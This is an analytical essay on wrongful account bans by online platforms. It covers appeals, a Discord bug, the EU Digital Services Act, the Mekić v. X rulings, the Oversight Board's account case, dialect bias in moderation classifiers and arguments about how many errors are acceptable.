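Appeals save effort because the platform reviews only the cases that users dispute. Suppose the example platform bans all 1,395,000 flagged accounts, and 20% of the legitimate users and 3% of the abusers appeal. Staff with the same accuracy as before could decide the resulting 126,000 appeals in 6,300 hours. They would restore 89,100 legitimate accounts and 1,350 abusive ones.

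That saves about 14 legitimate users per hour, more than either kind of advance review. But 405,900 legitimate users would remain banned, eight times as many as if the platform had reviewed every account beforehand, and nearly all of them would be people who never appealed.

Abusers appeal because it takes little effort and an old account with real followers is valuable. They may also learn from the outcome what the platform can detect. If all 900,000 abusers on the example platform used a program to file appeals, the queue would be eight times as long. Staff would still restore the same 89,100 legitimate accounts, but they would need 50,000 hours and also restore 45,000 abusers' accounts. A platform can discourage this by penalizing hopeless appeals, though this may also deter honest users who aren't sure they are in the right.

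Automating the decisions on appeals makes the queue affordable. The Oversight Board objects that appeals are ineffective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". Some people told the Board that Meta had refused their appeals within moments. An automated appeal can work if it brings in new evidence, as Google's text-message check does. A written explanation is also new evidence, but a program can't easily tell whether it is true, because the student and the spammer can both claim to have just moved into a university residence.

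Some users told the Board that they couldn't appeal, or that they had opened new accounts to pay for Meta's subscription with customer support and still got no useful help. Some said that Meta then disabled the new accounts because it doesn't allow banned users to open another. *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, an article by Board member McConnell, credits Meta with launching an AI support assistant in 2026 that can show users why Meta removed a post, how to appeal and what happens next.

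### Discord's upload pause that became a ban

The Discord bans mentioned earlier, some of which lasted up to two months, happened even though the company had a mild first step, human review and an automatic way to lift restrictions. Its software compares images with known harmful material and flags those that are similar. Discord knew that this produced false positives, so the system was supposed to only pause the user's uploads until a member of staff had looked at the image.

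A bug made the system ban the account instead. According to Discord's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, the same bug stopped the ban from lifting automatically after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

An error at Discord affected about 8,200 accounts from May until early July, and then about 200 more in a single weekend. Those 200 were banned for pictures containing grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens. Users began to complain in public, and Discord acknowledged the error on 7 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). It restored all the accounts and said that it "should have caught this sooner".

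Discord says its reviewers correctly decided that a Minecraft inventory did not deserve a ban, but their decision had no effect on the user's account. In *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, Windows Central finds it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding otherwise.

If reviewers normally cleared a picture within a day and the bans lasted a month on average, the bug multiplied the harm of each mistake by 30 or more, since a ban takes away much more than uploads. Measures of the classifier's precision would not have revealed the bug, because it didn't make the image matching less accurate. A daily count of accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would have revealed it in May.

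The grid bans probably exposed the bug because people who had lost their accounts over chessboards could easily see what they had in common. The earlier 8,200 cases, by contrast, involved a variety of harmless images over two months.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act turns several of these tools into duties. The Council of the EU's text requires platforms to apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". The statement of reasons that a restricted user receives must cover:

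- what the platform has restricted and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts it relied on;
- whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision;
- which law or rule the user is supposed to have broken, and why;
- how to challenge the decision.

In *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a book on the Act, Husovec (2024) notes that a platform can generate these statements automatically. He also considers the exemption for bulk commercial spam narrow. The student's petition isn't commercial, so she would be entitled to an explanation even if the platform thought she was posting it in bulk.

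Her case is less clear if the platform acted on her friend requests alone. The duty to give reasons applies to restrictions based on "information provided by" the user, which could be read to exclude bans for behaviour. Husovec thinks the Act's rules on content are meant to include behaviour. For many spam and fake-account bans, whether the duty applies depends on that reading.

A user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after it informs them of the restriction. If the complaint shows that the restriction was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Micro and small companies are exempt from these rules.

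The staffing rule could be expensive, depending on what counts as supervision. Three minutes of human review for each of the 165 million decisions that EU users have contested would have taken more than 8 million hours. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for each appeal, so a platform might argue that a quick look at a program's recommendation is enough.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, such as Appeals Centre Europe. The body has to decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, which is a long wait for someone like a baker who takes orders through Instagram. It can't force the platform to accept the result, but both sides must take part in good faith, and users can still go to court. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to pay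 its costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. Having to pay when it loses gives the platform a financial reason to be more careful about restricting accounts.

### Danny Mekić against X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, found out from other people that X had restricted his account. In October 2023 he had shared a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse. X's automated system linked the post to child sexual exploitation. For a time, X left his account out of its search suggestions, hid his posts from search results and stopped showing them to people who didn't follow him.

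X didn't tell the user that it had restricted his account. When he wrote to ask, he got a standard reply that mentioned no restriction. In January 2024, after he had gone to court, X's lawyer confirmed that one of his posts had triggered the restriction, that the post had broken no rule and that X had lifted the restriction.

X restricted a paying subscriber's account after an automated system suspected that one of his posts contained child abuse images. He represented himself in a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000, and in July the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had broken its contract with him. X relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, but the judge held that such terms were unfair to consumers. The judge agreed that preventing the spread of child abuse images can justify a restriction, but the post contained none, and the automated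 system's suspicion didn't change the outcome.

The judge awarded Mekić $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days of the restriction. X also had to give him an effective point of contact within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. The judge concluded that X had failed to give proper reasons, but refused to issue a formal declaration on that point because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, nonetheless describes the decision as a declaration that X had broken the Digital Services Act.

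X argued that it couldn't be expected to explain every restriction on such a large service. The judge replied that the Act demands more of large platforms. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) accepts that explanations could help spammers avoid detection. But he considers this mostly a theoretical problem for now, because many platforms still don't give the explanations the law requires.

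A related case tested how much an explanation would help abusers. Mekić used EU data protection law to demand his records, and a court ordered X to explain the automated decision or pay €4,000 a day. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that X offered him some of the information if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused to sign.

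X later released its internal notes on Mekić's account with large parts blacked out. On appeal, the judges read the complete notes and considered each part separately, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). They allowed X to withhold employees' names. X could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bots could use them to learn how fast its systems respond and the date was enough for Mekić. But X had to disclose most of the rest, including labels from its spam filter, because it hadn't shown that disclosing them would help anyone get around its systems. The ruling suggests that a platform can tell users a lot about a decision while withholding the few details that would help spammers.

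Under the contract ruling, wrongful restrictions cost a platform little. Suppose every legitimate user on the example platform could claim $1.87 for a wrongful restriction. Reviewing all the flagged accounts would prevent 445,500 of those claims and save the platform $833,000, or about $12 for each hour of review. Many companies would find it cheaper to pay the claims than to review the accounts. But other awards have been much larger. Leerssen mentions a Belgian court that ordered Meta to pay the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279 under data protection law for wrongly and secretly limiting his visibility.

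### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a banned account, which belonged to an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. He had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had referred the case, and the Board agreed with the permanent ban.

The restriction in this case wasn't wrongful, and the Board used the case mainly to criticise how Meta handles bans in general. Meta had failed to act quickly on either threat, and the journalist got a proper review only because she knew people who worked at the company. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the man who posted the threats, since quicker penalties might have given him a chance to change his behaviour.

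The Board also found that Instagram has almost no penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta can suspend a Facebook account for a limited time, but its only temporary penalty on Instagram is to stop the user from broadcasting live. Meta had done this to the banned user ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of those never do, so the Board doubted that the penalty deters people. It suggested making accounts read-only for a while instead. A temporary suspension would also limit the damage when Meta gets a case wrong.

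Meta's published rules were hard to follow. Users could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes according to one page, and after ten according to another. Meta had not publicly listed the penalties that apply on Instagram.

Under the Board's principles, Meta and other platforms should publish the number of strikes that leads to each penalty, tell users which rule they broke and whether automation played a part, and let banned users see their records and appeal. Users should be able to explain their side in writing. People should review borderline cases first, particularly where a single violation leads to a permanent ban. Platforms should also report how many accounts they disable and under which rules.

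These principles are not binding. The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations, and it still can't accept appeals from banned users. SMEX, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision but wants Meta to let users appeal every violation. It also says no reviewer should decide an appeal against their own decision.

More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's conditions, and most of the comments came from users who didn't understand their bans or thought they were wrong. Like appeals, these comments can't show how common wrongful bans are.

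None of these rules or decisions, including the Oversight Board's principles, sets a permitted error rate. The Digital Services Act makes platforms publish error rates, but a platform could restrict one legitimate user in 20 and still meet its duties to explain and reconsider each restriction. A regulator might well question whether such a system was proportionate. The Dutch contract ruling is stricter in one way, because X was liable for a single mistake however rare such mistakes were, but it applied to a paying customer who went to court over $1.87.

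## Who bears the mistakes, and is it fair to accept them?

People whose accounts look unusual are more likely to be wrongly restricted, and a low average error rate can hide a high one for them. Suppose 2% of the example platform's 99 million legitimate users behave unusually, and the loose threshold restricts 10% of them. If it restricted 0.3% of everyone else, the overall false positive rate would still be 0.5%, but 198,000 of the 495,000 wrongful restrictions, or 40%, would fall on that 2% of users.

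### Who looks like an abuser

Some innocent users are at risk because the training data contains few accounts like theirs. Others are well represented but share signals with abusers. For example, a program that looks for nudity may not distinguish an anatomical drawing from pornography very well. The illustrator Atalanta spent nine years building the Vulva Gallery, an Instagram project whose drawings the UK's National Health Service has used for teaching. Instagram removed the project, which was Atalanta's main source of income, according to The Fuller Project, a news organisation.

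ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025) describes a children's gym in Santa Barbara that lost its accounts while Meta was removing accounts linked to predatory behaviour. Nobody outside Meta knows which signals led to the removal, but a gym that posts pictures of children and exchanges messages with dozens of families shares some features with the accounts Meta was looking for. The owner also lost his personal account and one for his dog.

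The husky's account was probably restricted because of a link to the others. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, discovered in May 2026 that Instagram had suspended the accounts of both his podcast on queer and migrant life and a business lending equipment to queer and trans artists. They were suspended because they were linked to his Facebook account, which Meta had already taken down. Linking accounts helps a platform catch a spammer who runs fifty of them, but it also turns one mistake about a person into several restrictions. People who run a business or a community group alongside a personal account therefore have more to lose from each mistake.

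### Dialect and identity words

The best measurements of unequal errors concern posts rather than accounts. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Google examined Wikipedia editors' comments used to train toxicity classifiers. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. A classifier trained on these comments learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, so it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people described themselves as gay. Adding harmless examples that contained the same words reduced the problem without making the classifier noticeably worse overall.

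Sap and colleagues found a similar problem with dialect in 2019. Classifiers they trained on widely used collections of human-labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The labels were part of the cause. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. Douek's law review article *Governing Online Speech* (2021) cites this work along with a Brazilian study of drag queens' tweets, in which a Google tool rated some drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists.

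These classifiers are old, and platforms are now replacing them with large language models, which handle context better but haven't fully solved the problem. In 2024, Faisal and colleagues tested three of these models on toxic text in 60 varieties of language. The models' ratings were not fully consistent across dialects, although they differed more from human ratings than from one dialect to another. The accuracy figures that platforms report for each official EU language would not reveal a problem with one dialect of German.

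Recent evidence about accounts consists mostly of complaints. *Meta has a Censorship Problem*, published in November 2026 by the trans news site Assigned Media, cites a count by the campaign group Repro Uncensored of more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts that Meta suspended within a week, though they had apparently not broken its rules. The suspensions could reflect bias, or a network of activists could have found them by looking hard for suspensions of one kind. Meta restricts so many accounts every week that fifty from almost any large group would be easy to find. A campaign group can't work out a rate without knowing how many such accounts exist and how many other accounts Meta wrongly suspended in the same week.

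### Tumblr's wrongful bans

In March 2026 an automated system at the blogging site Tumblr banned a batch of accounts in one afternoon. Many users who complained said the bans seemed to fall mainly on trans women. *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked* (Bonifield, 2026) quotes Tumblr's owner, Automattic, as saying that its system had "incorrectly flagged several users, including, but not limited to, members of the trans community". Automattic switched the system off, restored those users' accounts and apologised.

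Automattic also said that there was "no evidence that trans users were disproportionately among the sub-200 accounts impacted". Both statements can be true, because the users who contacted the press were not a random sample, and people who know each other notice each other's bans. But "no evidence" could also mean that nobody could check, since a blogging site may not know which of its users are trans.

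The test would be simple. If trans women made up 5% of active users and the errors were unrelated to gender, a batch of 200 mistaken bans would include about 10 trans women. Chance alone would produce 20 or more less than 1% of the time. Automattic has the list of banned accounts and could have asked an outside researcher to read the blogs and count how many belonged to trans women.

Tumblr's history gave its users a reason to be suspicious. In 2018, under a previous owner, it banned adult content and enforced the ban with an automatic filter. According to EFF's *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, the company admitted beforehand that the filter would make mistakes, and the filter then flagged posts about design patents. Bonifield reports that the ban also led to allegations of discrimination against LGBTQ+ content. Tumblr settled these with New York City's human rights commission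 in 2022, agreeing to a review of its algorithms and changes to its appeals process.

### Why errors can't be equal in every sense

Better data can remove some unequal treatment, but even a well-built classifier faces a mathematical limit. Take two groups of a million accounts each. In the first, people connect from home, and 1% of accounts are abusive. In the second, people use shared connections, such as those in student residences and internet cafés, and 5% are abusive. Suppose that in the home group the platform catches 80% of abusive accounts (its recall) and 80% of the accounts it restricts are abusive (its precision). It then restricts 8,000 abusers and 2,000 legitimate users, or about 0.2% of the group's legitimate users. In the shared group, the platform could match any two of these three rates, but not all three.

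| | Home group | Shared group, same precision and recall | Shared group, same false positive rate and recall | Shared group, same precision and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers restricted | 8,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 7,677 |
| Legitimate users restricted | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,919 | 1,919 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1.05% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
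| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15% |

In every version, one measure differs from the home group's. The reason follows from the definition of precision. With b for the base rate, q for precision and r for recall, the false positive rate f is

f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − q) / q × r

The first term is 1/99 in the home group and 1/19 in the shared group, about 5.2 times as large. If q and r are the same in both groups, f must also be about 5.2 times as high there. With the same q and r, f can be equal across groups only if their base rates are equal or the classifier never restricts a legitimate user, in which case f is zero for everyone.

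Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in a study of scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about the scores themselves around the same time. If a score is calibrated within each group, the average score for abusers and the average score for legitimate users can't both match across the two groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

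Precision and the false positive rate can both be equal across the two groups, as the last column shows, although people sometimes summarise these results as saying they can't. But the platform then misses 85% of the abusers in the shared group, and some of the people those abusers go on to harm may well live in the same residences. If the platform's signals separate abusive from legitimate accounts equally well in both groups, it can match the false positive rate and recall instead. Precision in the shared group then rises to 95% because more of its accounts are abusive. But the platform would leave some accounts there unrestricted that are more likely to be abusive than some it restricts in the home group.

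By contrast, a platform that catches the same share of abusers everywhere, at the same precision, would be five times as likely to restrict the student with the petition as an equally innocent person who lives alone. That gap depends only on the two base rates, and therefore on how many abusers use connections like hers. The platform has treated her fairly if it owes her the same strength of evidence as anyone else, but not if it owes her the same chance of being left alone.

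Platforms can't use the theorem to excuse the dialect errors. When a classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse, its speakers can face both a higher false positive rate and lower precision, and better training data can improve both. A platform should also be careful about defending its errors by citing a group's high base rate, because that rate is calculated from reviewers' labels. If reviewers misread a group's jokes as threats, the group will seem to contain more abusers than it does.

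### Extra protection for prominent accounts

Meta's cross-check programme protects certain users from the company's enforcement mistakes. If the automated system flags a post by one of these users, the post gets a second layer of review before Meta can remove it. *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says Meta built the programme to prevent over-enforcement, and *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* presents it as a safeguard against false positives.

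According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's cross-check list covered millions of accounts, including those of celebrities and politicians, and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* cites The Wall Street Journal's original finding that the programme exempted high-profile users from some or all of the rules. The Oversight Board began reviewing the programme in October 2021 at Meta's request, and concluded in an opinion published in December 2022 that it put business interests ahead of human rights. The Board's recommendations included splitting the list into separate systems, so that accounts protected for commercial reasons would no longer compete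 for reviewers with those protected for the public interest. In mid-2025 Meta was still carrying out the recommendations.

There is a reasonable argument for a programme that gives posts from large accounts extra review. Wrongly removing a post by someone with a million followers affects far more people than removing one by someone with a thousand. But if the post really is a threat or a scam, leaving it up also exposes a thousand times as many people to it. Both harms grow with the audience, so their ratio stays roughly the same, and so does the threshold for removing a post. A large audience makes careful review more valuable, which justifies a quick second look but not leaving a flagged post up while it waits in a queue.

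Fame is also a poor guide to who needs protection. Mistakes are most likely for people whose kind of account the classifier often gets wrong, and they do the most harm to people who depend on their accounts. A comedian with 3,000 followers or a baker who takes orders through Instagram may belong to both groups without being on a list of protected accounts. Prominent people also have other ways to get a mistake corrected, such as through a journalist or a friend at the company. Cross-check shows that Meta can reduce false positives for chosen accounts. Choosing those accounts based on past reversals, or from groups with known high error rates, would direct the same effort to people who need it more.

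### What banned users lose

In 2025 more than 500 people contacted the BBC to say that Meta had wrongly banned them. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes some of their cases. Yassmine Boussihmed had spent five years building an Instagram following of more than 5,000 for her dress shop in Eindhoven, and she lost clients when the account disappeared. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, was shut out for 12 days from private Facebook groups where patients share advice about treatment. He called them "my lifeline". *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) reports that a mother near Chicago lost access to a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

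Groups can lose their archives and their partners. PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, lost its Instagram page, and its founder told Ströbele Romero that the work of thousands of people disappeared with it. Festivals that had worked with the group began to ask whether it was stable, and some stopped replying. Even if Instagram restored the page and its pictures, those festivals might not return.

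Many of these users also faced an accusation. Ryan, a former teacher in London whose name the BBC changed, lost his Instagram account in May for supposedly breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time on Facebook too. He feared the police would come to his door. For someone who works with children, even a private accusation of this kind can be worse than losing the account.

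The New York Times reported more cases in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for breaking its fraud rules. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told them which post was the problem. It rejected their appeal a week later and said they couldn't ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. The Next Web reports that hackers had taken them over, so the system may have correctly detected abuse on her accounts but wrongly penalized her for it. In Europe, a ban can extend to WhatsApp, which many people there use to arrange work and childcare.

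These cases show how severe a wrongful restriction can be, but not how common it is, because journalists hear from people with serious losses and pick the clearest stories. Meta denied that it had a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram, apart from an error affecting Facebook groups. In July 2025 it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If one removal in 1,000 was a mistake, 635 people were falsely accused; if one in 20 was, nearly 32,000 were. The BBC received 500 emails about bans of every kind, which is consistent with either number.

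Meta restored many accounts after reporters called, which suggests that ordinary appeals had missed mistakes that someone at the company could recognise within hours.

### The case for accepting some mistakes

Douek makes the best-developed argument that platforms are right to accept some errors. She writes mainly about speech and posts, but most of her reasoning also applies to accounts.

She starts from the fact that errors are unavoidable at this scale, and the overlap between legitimate and abusive accounts supports this. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop profiteering. Its systems blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals and let scammers' advertisements through. A critic could always have found examples of both errors, so a single example is weak evidence of whether the ban was a good idea.

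Missed abuse has victims too. The journalist in the Oversight Board's first account case told the Board that the man who posted her face behind a bullseye had also stalked her offline, and that his followers had threatened her too. She had to take security measures that restricted her work and private life. Douek points to research suggesting that harassment discourages its targets from speaking, so removing it may leave more people free to speak.

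If both errors hurt people and a platform can't avoid both, every threshold favours some people over others. Leaving all doubtful accounts alone is also a choice, and it harms the people whom the missed abusers deceive or threaten. Douek concludes that platforms and lawmakers should ask which errors to prefer and how many are reasonable. She bases this on two principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing a restriction against the other interests at stake, and probability means accepting that enforcement will sometimes be wrong. She contrasts them with an older approach she calls "posts-as-trumps", in which the right to post usually overrides any competing interest.

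She also makes a practical argument, taken from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, that a procedure designed to allow for some errors often makes fewer than one that is supposed to make none, because its designers can plan for them. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, did something like this when it offered its customers a tool to find known images of child abuse. It explained publicly that a loose matching threshold would overwhelm investigators with false reports and a strict one would miss images, and it let each site choose its own threshold.

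This argument shows that some errors are acceptable, but it doesn't justify any particular error rate. Douek says she isn't defending a specific rate, and that doing so would be practically impossible without verified figures. She also recognizes that error rates could become an excuse for negligence. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg called Facebook's failure to remove a militia's page in Kenosha, Wisconsin, an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported an event on that page 455 times, two thirds of all event reports that day. The argument also doesn't cover avoidable errors, such as the software bug that got people banned from Discord over pictures of chessboards.

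### Ten guilty for one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that is the right standard for courts, one might ask why platforms should be allowed a looser one.

In the cost formula, Blackstone's ratio makes restricting an innocent person ten times as bad as missing an abuser, so a platform should restrict an account only when the probability of abuse is at least 10/11, or about 91%. The example platform should therefore use its strict threshold, which remained the best choice at ratios of up to about 30. Even Blackstone's ratio would allow it to wrongly restrict 19,800 people, because the ratio sets only the relative weight of the two errors, not a maximum number of either.

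By coincidence, Meta's estimated precision for removed posts on Facebook is also about 91%, or ten correct removals for each mistake. But that is an average, and many of the removals nearest the threshold probably fall short of Blackstone's standard.

The usual reply is that losing an account is less serious than going to prison. Douek notes that the consequences can be serious but usually fall short of a state's punishments. She adds that no legal system guarantees a correct decision, although American free speech law comes close to allowing no false positives. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, distinguish prevention, which stops objectionable speech before it appears and works as a form of censorship, from punishment, which condemns it afterwards. Many account restrictions are mainly preventive. Requiring a phone check doesn't imply wrongdoing, and a hold on an account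 that may have been hijacked protects its owner. People accept much weaker evidence for an airport search than for a conviction, because a search is brief and implies no guilt.

The reply works for those milder responses but not for a permanent ban that labels someone a danger to children. Such a ban condemns the person and can cost them their income, without most of the protections a court provides. A defendant knows the charge, sees the evidence and gets a hearing before the punishment starts. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas whom Instagram suspended under the same policy as Ryan, never found out which post was responsible. She could only guess that it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. A platform that wants to rely on weak evidence should therefore keep the restriction mild and leave out the accusation.

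### One user pays and others benefit

When a platform mistakenly bans a dress shop while trying to catch more scammers, the owner loses her clients so that strangers can avoid being cheated. She didn't agree to this. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person to benefit others, even when the total benefit is larger than the harm.

A defender of accepting some false positives can answer that nobody picks out the wrongly restricted user in advance. Every user benefits from less spam and fraud, and every user runs a small risk of a wrongful restriction. If people had to choose a detection threshold before knowing whether they would be wrongly restricted, most would accept some risk in exchange for the protection. Societies reason this way about vaccines, which very occasionally injure someone who would otherwise have stayed healthy.

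That answer works only if the risk is spread fairly evenly, and it often isn't. The ordinary users in the example at the start of this section had a risk of 0.3% and would probably accept it. The unusual 2% had a risk of 10% for about the same benefit, and many of them could have predicted their higher risk. Someone who posts about queer nightlife or teaches sex education, for example, has already seen similar accounts wrongly restricted.

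A platform could answer much of this objection by spending more on the users who bear the extra risk, for example by having a person review their accounts before a ban. It could also compensate people it has wronged, as many countries do for vaccine injuries. A Dutch court awarded a wrongly restricted subscriber of X $1.87, which is too little to be meaningful compensation.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

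Knowingly accepting a system's mistakes is harder to defend when people have no way to get them corrected. Douek agrees with this objection. She writes that mistakes are "inevitable, but not always acceptable", and that platforms that accept errors need to provide some way to challenge and correct them. York and McSherry (2020), writing for EFF in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, made a similar demand when the pandemic sent human reviewers home. According to Douek, EFF credited the platforms for being frank about the mistakes they expected and accepted their decision under the circumstances. In a podcast episode from STLR Conversations (2022), Douek goes further and recommends regulating platforms as if they were government agencies, with similar duties of transparency and accountability.

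Correcting mistakes carries risks for platforms, because spammers appeal too and detailed explanations can help them avoid detection. Those risks are reasons to design appeals carefully, but much of what users describe is simply broken. When Fran Soza Martínez clicked on the link to contest his ban, he got a notice that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any. PRAZZLE's founder paid for Meta's premium support and spoke to a person once, but that person couldn't help. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as European law requires, but didn't answer when she asked whether a human always oversees appeals.

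Notebookcheck reports that Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about platforms that restricted accounts, content or services without properly explaining why. The coordinator has opened 26 proceedings against companies, several of them over explanations and complaint handling.

Ryan's second ban suggests that clearing an account doesn't help for long if the classifier gives it the same high score the next day. A platform has to record that a person examined the signals and found them innocent, and stop the same evidence from triggering another ban. Otherwise the people most likely to need an appeal will have to appeal repeatedly.

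This objection therefore sets a condition that many platforms have yet to meet. The case for accepting a mistake is fairly strong if the user can get it corrected within a day. If she can't, she bears a permanent loss from an error the platform expected to make, and the platform can't justify leaving that error in place just because some errors were unavoidable.

### Users who can't leave

A shop that wrongly bans a customer usually loses her to a competitor, so the shop has a reason to be careful and the customer has an alternative. A user banned from a dominant network can open an account elsewhere, but not all of her friends and customers will follow her. Some critics therefore argue that error rates that might be acceptable on a small forum are unacceptable on a very large platform.

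Douek doubts that smaller platforms would solve the problem, because the same volume of speech would produce about as many errors, spread over more companies. She is probably right about the number of errors, but each one can do more harm when the company is larger. A seller who divides her customers among five independent marketplaces keeps most of her income if one bans her by mistake. But if one company runs the marketplace, the messaging service and the network where she advertises, a single error can cut her off from all three.

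A large platform can fairly answer that its size makes missed abuse worse too, since a scammer there can reach more people. It may also have more money for detection and review than a dozen small rivals would. But neither point justifies closing a user's accounts on other services because of a suspected breach on one. Unless a company suspects that someone has hijacked the account, it could let a banned Instagram user keep WhatsApp, download her photographs and tell her followers where to find her. It could do this without changing its threshold for restricting accounts, and a spammer would gain little from most of it, although the message to followers would need limits.
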